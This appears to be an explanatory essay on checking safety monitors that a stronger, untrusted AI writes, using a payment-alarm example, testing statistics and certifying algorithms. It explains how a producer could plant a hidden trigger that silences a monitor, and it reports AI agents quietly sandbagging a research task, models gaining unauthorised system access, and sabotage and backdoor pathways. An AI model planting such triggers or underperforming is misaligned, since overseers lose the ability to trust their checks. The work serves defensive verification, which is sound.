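# Checking safety tools written by a more capable, untrusted AI model

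## What must be checked when a stronger model writes the safety tools?

Software verification, which checks whether a program does what it should, usually assumes that the programmer wants the program to work. That assumption has become less safe in AI laboratories, where language models now write much of the code, including some that monitors or restrains language models. The model that writes a safety tool may also be more capable than the people who must approve it. If the model had aims that its developers never intended, a tool that failed at the right moment would serve those aims. The people approving the tool could not count on outwitting the model, but they could still choose carefully what to check.

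Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The company wants an alarm whenever the agent makes a payment over 1,000 without an approval in the previous 24 hours, and it asks a strong model to write the program that raises the alarm. The strong model is the producer. The verifier decides whether to accept the program, and could be an accountant who reads a little code, a short checking program, or an older and weaker model that the company trusts more. The user is the company, which relies on the program and bears the loss if it fails.

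The program is a monitor, which watches a system's actions and raises an alarm or blocks an action when the system breaks a rule. This one reads a log of approvals and payments.

| Time | Entry in the log | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Approval | None |
| Monday 15:00 | Payment of 4,000 | Silence: the approval is 6 hours old |
| Tuesday 08:30 | Payment of 900 | Silence: the amount is under the limit |
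| Tuesday 10:00 | Payment of 2,500 | Alarm: the latest approval is 25 hours old |

The payment monitor is rule-based, so a person can find the rule in its code. A company might also commission a tripwire, a test suite or a trained classifier from the same producer. A tripwire is a monitor that watches for one specific event that should never happen, such as the agent opening the file that holds the bank passwords. A test suite is a collection of sample inputs with their expected results, here a few hundred invented logs marked where an alarm belongs. People use test suites to decide whether other tools are good enough, so a gap in the suite can let a bad monitor through. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples to label payments as normal or suspicious, and it contains no rule that a person can read.

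### The terms

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. For the payment monitor, write $a_i$ for the amount of payment $i$ and $t_i$ for its time. The monitor must satisfy, for every payment in every possible log,

$$\text{alarm at } i \iff a_i > 1000 \text{ and no approval has a time } s \text{ with } t_i - 24\text{h} \le s \le t_i.$$

The formula fixes details that the English sentence leaves open. A payment of exactly 1,000 needs no approval, an approval exactly 24 hours old still counts, and one approval covers any number of payments. The company may not want one approval to cover several payments, and it may not have considered that an agent could avoid needing approval by paying out 900 at a time. A monitor can therefore meet its specification perfectly and still allow payments the company would want to block.

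A monitor can violate its specification in two ways. It misses a violation if it stays silent when the agent breaks the rule, as when no alarm sounds at 10:00 on Tuesday. It raises a false alarm if it sounds when the agent has broken no rule, as at 15:00 on Monday. False alarms also reduce safety, because staff soon mute a monitor that sounds fifty times a day and then miss the real violations it detects.

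Suppose the monitor must justify not raising an alarm on Monday afternoon by giving the line number of the 09:00 approval. A checking program of a few lines can open the log there, confirm that the entry is an approval and subtract its time from the payment's. The line number is a certificate, also called a witness, which is extra data that lets a simple checker confirm a claim. The monitor may need clever code to search many millions of log entries quickly, but the checker only has to look at one. Alarms are harder to certify because the claim is that no valid approval exists. If the company keeps a complete list of approvals in time order, the certificate can name two neighbouring approvals, one that is too old and one that came after the payment. If no approval came after the payment, the certificate can name the end of the list instead of the second approval. Either way, there is no approval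 in between that could be valid.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. It is complete if it accepts every true claim that comes with a correct certificate. A checker that confirms that the entry is an approval but doesn't compare the times is unsound, because it would accept a certificate that points to last year's approval. A checker that misreads midnight and rejects valid approvals entered at 00:00 is incomplete. Incompleteness causes delay and rework, but unsoundness is much worse when the producer is untrusted, because the producer chooses which claims to send and can exploit even one kind of false claim that the checker accepts.

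The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a check to be meaningful. For the payment monitor, it includes the checker, the specification, the compiler that turns the source code into a running program, the parser that reads "2,500" as a number, the clock, the hardware, and whatever writes the log. If the agent can pay through a channel that leaves no log entry, the monitor will raise no alarm and the checker will find no error, even if both work correctly.

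### Three different claims

A verifier might want to confirm that the monitor gave the right output for a single input, for example that it was right not to raise an alarm about Monday's payment of 4,000. The verifier can settle this without reading the monitor's code, and can do so each time the monitor gives an output.

A different claim is that the program is harmless to run. The payment monitor reads every transaction, and the company will probably run it continuously with access to financial records. Before installing it, a cautious verifier would want to know that it cannot alter the log, send the records elsewhere or use up the machine's memory. Passing this test doesn't show that the monitor works, because a program that does nothing would also pass.

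The most demanding claim is that the program raises the alarms in the specification, and no others, for every log that could occur. A year of correct answers does not establish this, because next year's logs will be different. Showing that the program is harmless does not establish it either, because a program that does nothing is harmless but raises no alarms. A monitor that raises exactly the right alarms could still do harm, for example by copying the company's accounts to an outside server, unless the specification forbids that.

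Computer scientists have developed separate methods for checking these claims. Certifying algorithms and program checkers are used to check single answers. A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate along with each answer, while a program checker tests answers that come without one. Proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that a simple checker can verify, was developed to show that a program is safe to run. Proving that a program does its whole job usually takes more work, and it requires a specification of the whole job.

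### Honest errors and deliberate flaws

The monitor might subtract the time of the latest approval from the time of the payment and stay silent if the result is 24 hours or less. An approval dated a year ahead would pass this plausible-looking check because the result would be negative, so an agent able to enter one such approval could pay out anything it liked for a year without triggering an alert. A tired programmer might well write this code by mistake, and a producer that planned to exploit the flaw might write the same code, so reading it would not reveal whether the flaw was deliberate.

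The verifier has to search for deliberate faults differently from honest errors. Honest errors occur without regard to the checking, so one that affects many payments will tend to show up in a sample of payments. A producer that wants the monitor to fail can place the fault where it expects nobody to look. It can use a hidden trigger, which is a rare input that makes the program deliberately behave differently, such as one particular invoice number. Ordinary testing has almost no chance of hitting it. Clear comments, a good record on earlier tasks and a test suite from the same producer are reasons to trust an honest programmer, but they lose their value as evidence when a dishonest one would take care to supply them too. The producer also learns something from each rejection about what the verifier can catch.

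Safety tools sometimes fail through honest error and stay broken for months. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, meant to catch requests about biological weapons never ran on a system that collected feedback from contractors. This left 133 million chats unscreened, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A commentary on the site yage.ai, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), says that a switch for internal testing turned off blocking and, by accident, the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan the stored conversations. Its staff read 62 that the scan had flagged and found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help. Sending a single planted violation through the system at any point in those months would have exposed the gap.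 The same test would tell a verifier very little about a monitor with a hidden trigger, because that monitor would catch every violation except those containing the trigger.

Mild forms of deliberate underperformance have happened too. The same commentary describes an experiment in which several Claude agents, sharing one notebook, were asked to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent reasoned that the work amounted to evading safety monitoring. Although it recognised the task as legitimate research, it stopped looking for new techniques, only refined old ones, and recorded the decision in the notebook. Other agents followed. The automated scores stayed normal, and three days passed before someone who found progress slow opened the notebook. No safeguard failed as a result, and the agents had written down their reasons plainly. A model with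 worse motives would presumably not record them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to earlier experimental scenarios, includes more pointed case studies of frontier models sabotaging code while working as autonomous agents.

A verifier does not have to decide between the two explanations if it can confirm that the monitor is right on every input. The faulty subtraction breaks the specification whatever the reason for it, so a sound check of the full claim would reject it. Formal methods are attractive when the producer is untrusted mainly because their results do not depend on the producer's motives.

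### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's own documents show that the situation is real. Anthropic states in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that it used the model across research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, "in settings both with and without human operators". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, by August, the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. This covers production code in general, so the share of monitoring code could be higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be zero because Anthropic lists safeguards among the model's uses.

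Models also do some of the verifying. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of proposed code changes among the measures that can block a harmful action. The Opus 4.6 report describes how Anthropic gave the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5, its full training codebase and asked it to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for whether it might reward power-seeking. No score exceeded 18, excluding a few environments on which the grader failed to run. The scores don't come with proof that others can check, so their reliability depends on the older model's judgement and honesty.

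Other companies also use AI agents internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, such as by altering the results of safety research. The Opus 4.6 report describes how small distortions might build up into "unwarranted trust in some safeguard that the model later exploits". METR (2026), reviewing that report, lists the eight pathways to harm that Anthropic considered, three of which bear directly on safety tools. In diffuse sandbagging, the producer would put slightly less than its best effort into safety work everywhere. In targeted sabotage, it would spoil a chosen project,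 such as the payment monitor. With a code backdoor, it would leave a way in for a future model.

Anthropic rates the overall danger as small. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gave nearly the same rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The change reflects doubt more than new evidence of bad intent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during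 testing, after a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

Outside reviewers broadly accept the low figure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the company's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low. The company gave METR much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

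These ratings concern catastrophe, which is much more severe than a faulty monitor. They also leave out some ways a monitor can be faulty. In February Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes work among the possible causes of harm, but the August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and lack of ability, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August document.

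The case for the low rating rests largely on evidence about the producer: current models lack strong covert capabilities, widespread hidden misalignment would probably have been noticed by now, and human researchers stay involved and sceptical enough to notice serious sandbagging. Mowshowitz finds the conclusion reasonable for present models but several of the arguments weak. He expects people to discover conscious sandbagging over time but is less sure they would notice a model that simply lacks motivation. He also questions whether Anthropic can be sure it would notice such problems, since it missed the unintended internet access until it searched old records.

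Evidence of this kind is also hard to extend to stronger models. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 report that its argument from experience with earlier models could not show in advance that all future models would be safe. The company was less confident than before about an unreleased model it calls Model 2, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic accepts that if models did have strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would fail too. A sound check of the payment monitor itself would still hold in that case, provided the model had not compromised the trusted base.

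## How much can code review and testing establish?

The usual way to check the payment monitor is to run it on sample logs and have someone read the code. Both methods find many faults, and simple arithmetic shows how much a test that finds none proves.

### What passing tests prove

Suppose the monitor gives the wrong answer on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it meets in use, and the verifier tests it on $n$ inputs picked independently from the same source. The chance that it passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is so high that this chance falls below 5%, a clean run would have been a surprise, and the verifier can rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for small $p$ gives

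$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a monitor passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The calculation uses only the monitor's outputs, so it also holds for a trained classifier.

The choice of sample matters as much as its size. If one payment in 1,000 breaks the rule, 3,000 ordinary payments will contain about three violations on average, but there is a 5% chance that they contain none, in which case a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass. The verifier should therefore test violations separately. If 3,000 planted violations all set off the alarm, the rate of missed violations is probably below 0.1%. Engineers similarly rate a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system by its probability of failure on demand because, like a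 tripwire, it only has to act when something else has gone wrong.

### Very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 worked out how much testing would be needed for software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical aviation requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years to produce a failure.

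Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a shortcut in which a tester plots how fast the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extends the line. One program from an earlier experiment failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take around 340,000 years.

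Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If the observer has nothing else to go on, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

which gives an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours needs to have watched a billion. Part of the trouble is that many faults are very quiet. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

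An observer could start with more confidence than this but would need grounds for it, and a good track record provides only limited grounds. If a way of producing software has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten good monitors from the same producer would therefore justify 11/12, or 92%, confidence in the eleventh. Even that assumes that the eleventh job is like the other ten, and a producer planning sabotage could do good work until a job where sabotage would matter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the drafters of the international safety standard IEC 61508 also accept that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, although they highly recommend such tests for the most critical software.

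Monitors may be easier to test than aircraft software. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that handles inputs rarely but that a tester can run quickly. Suppose the payment monitor handles one payment a minute and a tester can run it on a payment in a microsecond. Showing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours would take about 1.8 trillion clean tests, or three weeks on one machine. The tester also has to know the right answer for each test. Butler and Finelli warn that finding it often takes longer than running the program, but it should be quick for a rule as short as the payment rule. Testing can therefore give very strong statistical evidence that accidental faults will rarely make a small rule-based monitor fail.

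### Why testing misses a hidden trigger

These calculations all assume that nobody placed the fault with the tests in mind. Suppose instead that the producer makes the monitor stay silent whenever a payment carries one particular 64-bit reference number. There are $2^{64}$ such numbers, so the chance that a billion random tests include the right one is

$$\frac{10^9}{2^{64}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-11},$$

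or about 5 in 100 billion. The three-week run of 1.8 trillion tests would have a chance of about one in 10 million. Even at a billion tests a second, a tester would need some 400 years for an even chance of hitting the trigger.

The $3/n$ bound still holds for this monitor, which fails on only a tiny fraction of random payments. But the bound doesn't protect the company, because an agent that has the reference number can hide a payment by attaching the number to it. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs be statistically representative of the inputs in use. Both 1993 papers deal with accidental faults, for which a tester can at least try to meet that condition, but no sample is representative when an adversary picks the input after testing.

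A clean run does not even count as weak evidence against a trigger. Say the company puts the chance of one at 1%, and an honestly written monitor passes the test suite 80% of the time. A producer careful enough to plant a trigger would presumably make everything else work, so assume that its monitor always passes. After a clean run, the chance of a trigger is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.8} \approx 1.2\%.$$

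The figure has gone up slightly, because some of the honest monitors would have failed.

The verifier can make testing more thorough by limiting the monitor's inputs. The payment rule depends only on the amount and the age of the latest approval. If the company passes the monitor only those two numbers, with amounts to two decimal places up to a million and ages in whole minutes up to just over a day, there are about 144 billion possible inputs. At a million tests a second, the verifier could try them all in 40 hours. This would reveal any trigger, provided the program keeps no memory between payments and cannot read anything else, such as the clock. The code that looks up the latest approval would still need its own check, and the verifier cannot test that code on every input because it has to read the whole log.

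### What human and AI reviewers find

Reviewers have one advantage over testers because the trigger has to be somewhere in the code they read. A careful person or model might notice an odd constant or a branch that no test enters. Most of the evidence on how often reviewers notice problems concerns ordinary bugs rather than hidden triggers.

In an early experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI also asked the contractors to confirm that a model reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught substantially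 more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors. The human reviewers wrote shorter critiques and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved.

CriticGPT also invented problems more often than people did, and longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims. Contractors who started from the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model and invented fewer problems. The code samples were short and none spanned several files, so the results are weak evidence of how well such critiques would work on a monitor inside a large system.

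OpenAI later found CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use and built a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the reviewer checks every proposed code change inside the company. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, it lost accuracy faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

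The same underlying model writes and reviews this code. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They have seen none so far, but say they have no clean way to measure this. They also warn teams against treating a review that finds no problems as a guarantee.

AI code reviewers improved quickly in 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model from the same family released five months earlier. The reviewers did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the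 change was merged (79.6% for the best) than on bugs that human reviewers had missed (64.2%), and scores fell by as much as 25.5% on private company code.

Such figures depend heavily on the scoring method. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) scored older models against everything human reviewers had flagged and found a best detection rate of 31%. Yang and colleagues object to this kind of scoring because human comments include trivial points and miss real problems.

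Yang and colleagues describe failures that are a problem for anyone checking code from an untrusted producer. AI reviewers had trouble with large changes and with bugs that depend on distant parts of a program. The best model mostly read code, running it in fewer than 10% of its steps. Some reviewers believed misleading descriptions and comments, which an untrusted producer would be free to write. Giving the AI's review to a person may not help. In a controlled study they cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones and saved no time.

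Searching a whole codebase is harder than reviewing one change. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025, and compared the models' findings with the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Models that had to audit a whole project in one go found under 1% of those bugs. When the researchers split each project into small groups of files, the best model found 20.8%. Judges accepted about 85% of the models' reports as real bugs, so the projects evidently contained far more bugs than the maintainers had fixed. The models tended to report faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed inputs that the program failed to handle.

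The models also found similar kinds of bug, so a second AI reviewer is less useful than it looks. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs independently, together they miss 9%. If they mostly miss the same bugs, together they can miss close to 30%. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about programs that separate teams write to the same requirements. When one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

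Shared blind spots also bias a popular method of estimating how many bugs remain. Category Labs, a company that works on the Monad blockchain, describes the method, which uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings. If one reviewer finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. Together they have found 25 different bugs, so about five remain. If the reviewers tend to notice the same things, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

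### Asking reviewers a sharper question

Category Labs also compared plain review with review against a formal specification. In June 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.8 code that checks whether accounts can pay their transaction fees. The code had a bug that had once crashed a test machine, even though the company had already proved the design correct. In repeated trials, the model missed the bug when it read the code alongside an informal design document. It missed the bug again, and produced a bogus argument, when it was given a formal specification and asked to sketch a proof. It found the bug when the company asked it to look for a counterexample, a case where the code breaks the specification.

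The other trials had mixed results. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a different design bug in plain review but found it while attempting a proof. GPT-5.4 found the same bug that month in plain review, and so did Opus 4.8 in June. Opus 4.8 also missed an apparently simple flaw in an early design but found another that was perhaps subtler. Category Labs considers its sample too small for firm conclusions and cannot say whether newer models had seen earlier discussions of some of the bugs in training.

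The company now writes the specification first, asks models for counterexamples, and attempts a proof only when they stop finding any. For the payment monitor, that would mean asking a model for a log on which the program and the formula disagree. An accountant can check such a log by hand, no matter how capable the model that found it is. If the model doesn't find one, such a log may still exist.

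### When flaws are rare, most flags are false

Suppose a company commissions 1,000 monitors, ten of which contain a planted flaw. A reviewer flags 70% of the flawed monitors, but also 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 99 | 106 |
| Passed | 3 | 891 | 894 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of the 106 flags (6.6%) are correct. If just one monitor in 1,000 were flawed, the share would fall below 1%. Even if the reviewer caught every flaw, only 10 of 109 flags would be correct. Cutting the false flags from 10% to 1% of sound monitors would help much more, since about 7 of 17 flags would then be correct. Real auditors may do worse than this invented reviewer. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people fully identified 17% of planted sabotages and Claude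 Fable 5.1 identified 32%. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6% of the people's flags would be correct.

A pass from the hypothetical reviewer lowers the chance that a monitor is flawed from 1% to about 0.3%, since 3 of the 894 monitors that passed are flawed. But this assumes that the reviewer would also catch 70% of flaws that a strong producer designed to get past it, and a detection rate measured on accidental bugs does not establish that.

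Developers of review tools have to trade off missed bugs against false flags. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents told to uncover every hidden issue can report so many spurious ones that the real issues are hard to pick out. OpenAI accepted somewhat more misses in return for fewer false flags, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. That seems sensible for everyday code. For a few hundred lines that guard the company's money, a verifier might prefer to miss fewer bugs and pay people to work through the extra flags.

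How much time a false warning wastes depends on how easily someone can dismiss it. A vague warning that the time handling looks suspicious could take an engineer all afternoon to check. A warning that comes with a specific log takes seconds to test, so a hundred false ones would do little harm.

### Where review and testing still help

Code review and testing work best at catching honest mistakes in common cases, which probably account for most of the faults in real monitors. For example, testing on a few dozen sample logs would expose a monitor that reads "2,500" as 2.5.

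Testing can also find bugs in parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. In an experiment on the blog kirancodes.me, a Claude agent spent a night running about 105 million tests, most on automatically generated inputs, against a file-compression library. The library's developers had proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

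People can also use examples to judge whether a specification makes sense. An accountant who cannot read the payment formula can still look at a log with five payments of 900 in an hour, see that the specification calls for no alert, and object. In a similar case, Category Labs had proved that its design would never accept a transaction that could not pay its fee. An internal review then found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, which the proved property did not rule out.

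## How can a simple program confirm a complex program's answer?

Testers need inputs with known answers, and these are scarce for hard problems, as Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt point out in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher ran into this problem with LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 they added a program that decides whether a graph is planar. A graph consists of points and edges that join some of them, and it is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. They tested the program on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossing edges. Finding the bug took them several days.

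The program used a well-known algorithm that had been proved correct, which was partly why users had believed its answer of "non-planar" without further evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should prove each answer in a way that its user can easily check. Such a program is called a certifying algorithm. Given an input $x$, it returns an answer $y$ and a certificate $w$, and a separate checker tests whether $w$ proves that $y$ is correct for $x$. The user has to trust the checker, but the program itself can be complicated and its code can stay secret.

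### What a certificate has to prove

Write $\varphi(x)$ if $x$ is a legal input, $\psi(x,y)$ if $y$ is a right answer for $x$, and $W(x,y,w)$ if the three pass the checker's test. The test has the witness property if, for all $x$, $y$ and $w$,

$$\varphi(x) \land W(x,y,w) \implies \psi(x,y).$$

If the input is legal and the certificate passes the test, the answer is right. McConnell and colleagues also informally require that the test be trivial to carry out and that this implication have a simple proof. The first requirement rules out a checker that solves the whole problem again. Without the second, the certificate could be a log of the program's computation. A checker could easily confirm that the log was accurate, but the user would still need a proof that the program was correct.

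The greatest common divisor is a small example. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and also returns the numbers 4 and −5, because

$$18 = 4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198.$$

The checker confirms this equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. Both tests are necessary, because 6 divides both numbers but isn't their greatest common divisor, and 36 equals $8 \times 252 - 10 \times 198$ but doesn't divide 198.

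A yes-or-no question usually needs a different kind of certificate for each answer. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two guests who have quarrelled sit together. If each guest is a point and each quarrel is an edge between two points, the host needs to colour every point red or blue so that each edge joins two different colours. A graph that allows this is called bipartite. The certificate for "yes" is the colouring, and the certificate for "no" is a cycle with an odd number of edges, such as three guests who have all quarrelled with each other. Colours have to alternate around a cycle, so the starting point of an odd cycle would need both colours.

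A program can find either certificate by colouring one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on. If an edge ends up with the same colour at both ends, the program follows the colouring back from each end to the start, and those two paths together with the edge contain an odd cycle. The user only has to see that this odd cycle rules out a two-colouring, and doesn't need to know how the program found it or that every non-bipartite graph has one.

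Planarity works the same way. A theorem from the early twentieth century, due to Kuratowski, shows that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the edges. One of them is five points that are all joined to each other. To see that nobody can draw this pattern flat, use Euler's formula, which applies to any connected planar drawing:

$$\text{points} + \text{regions} = \text{edges} + 2.$$

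Five points and ten edges would give seven regions. Each region has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two regions, so seven regions need at least 10.5 edges, but there are only ten. LEDA's new planarity test returned one of the two patterns whenever the answer was "non-planar". For planar graphs, it returned the order of the edges around each point. A checker can use that order to count the regions and test Euler's formula. The first certifying version was much slower than the old program on large graphs, but the developers later found one about as fast.

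### Proving that an answer is the best possible

Suppose a dating agency has six clients. Hana is willing to date Dan, Eli or Ana, and Ana, Ben and Cleo are all willing to date each other. The agency's program pairs Hana with Dan and Ben with Cleo, which leaves Eli and Ana unmatched. The agency wants to know whether a different arrangement could produce three dates.

A set of pairs in which nobody appears twice is called a matching. To certify that a matching is as large as possible, the program gives each person a number. Every possible pair must either include someone labelled 1 or consist of two people with the same label of 2 or more. Such a labelling is an odd-set cover. If $n_i$ people have the label $i$, then any matching $M$ satisfies

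$$|M| \le n_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each person labelled 1 can be in at most one pair, and a group of $n_i$ people can form at most half that many pairs among themselves. Here the program labels Hana 1, labels Ana, Ben and Cleo 2, and labels Dan and Eli 0. The bound is $1 + \lfloor 3/2 \rfloor = 2$, so two dates are the most that anyone could arrange.

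Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that a largest matching always has a labelling that meets the bound exactly. His proof is difficult, but the agency doesn't need it. LEDA's matching program has 280 lines of code and its checker has 26.

Linear programming gives certificates for a much wider range of problems. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits that are also weighted sums. For example, a workshop earns 3 for each chair and 2 for each stool, and can make at most four items a day, of which at most two can be chairs. With $x_1$ chairs and $x_2$ stools, it wants to maximise $3x_1 + 2x_2$. Two of each earns 10. The certificate is a pair of multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second:

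$$3x_1 + 2x_2 = 2(x_1 + x_2) + x_1 \le 2 \times 4 + 2 = 10.$$

No plan can earn more than 10, so this one is optimal. In general the problem is to maximise $c^Tx$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$. The multipliers $y$ must be non-negative and satisfy $y^TA \ge c^T$, which gives

$$c^Tx \le y^TAx \le y^Tb.$$

If the two ends are equal, $x$ is optimal. Finding the multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. The duality theorem guarantees that equality is attainable whenever both programs have solutions, but as with matchings, the user doesn't need the theorem's harder half to check the answer. Commercial solvers often round numbers, so the two ends may differ slightly. One remedy is to keep only the solver's choice of binding limits and recompute both ends in exact fractions.

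Simple checks can catch errors in complex programs. When a user asked Mathematica 4.2, a widely used mathematics program, for the smallest $x$ satisfying both $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, it returned 2. Substituting 2 into the first condition shows that the answer is wrong.

### Illegal inputs

The witness property guarantees nothing if the input is illegal. McConnell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of program by how they deal with this.

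A strongly certifying program stops on every input, and its certificate shows either that the input is illegal or that the answer is right. If the program returns a special symbol $\bot$ for illegal inputs, its test must satisfy

$$W(x,\bot,w) \implies \neg\varphi(x), \qquad W(x,y,w) \implies \psi(x,y) \text{ for } y \ne \bot.$$

McConnell and colleagues describe a program that colours planar graphs with five colours so that neighbouring points differ. Given any graph, it returns either such a colouring or a proof that the graph is not planar.

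An ordinary certifying program also stops on every input, but its certificate may show only that either the input is illegal or the answer is right, without showing which. One example is binary search, which looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. When it reports that a number is absent, its certificate is two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. Suppose it searches for 5 in the unsorted list 2, 7, 5, 9. It reports that 5 is absent and cites 2 and 7. This certificate passes the check, although 5 is in the list. The payment monitor's certificate for an alarm names two neighbouring approvals, so it has the same weakness if the list of approvals is out of order.

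Finally, a weakly certifying program may run forever on an illegal input. One example is a program that guesses at random until it finds a solution, where only problems with a solution are legal inputs. If every input is legal, the three definitions are equivalent.

A verifier who distrusts the producer should confirm that the input is legal or demand a strong certificate. The checker also needs its own copy of the input. To check a sorting program, for example, it has to confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the original list, because a program could return 1, 2, 3 whatever the original list contained.

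### Proving that no solution exists

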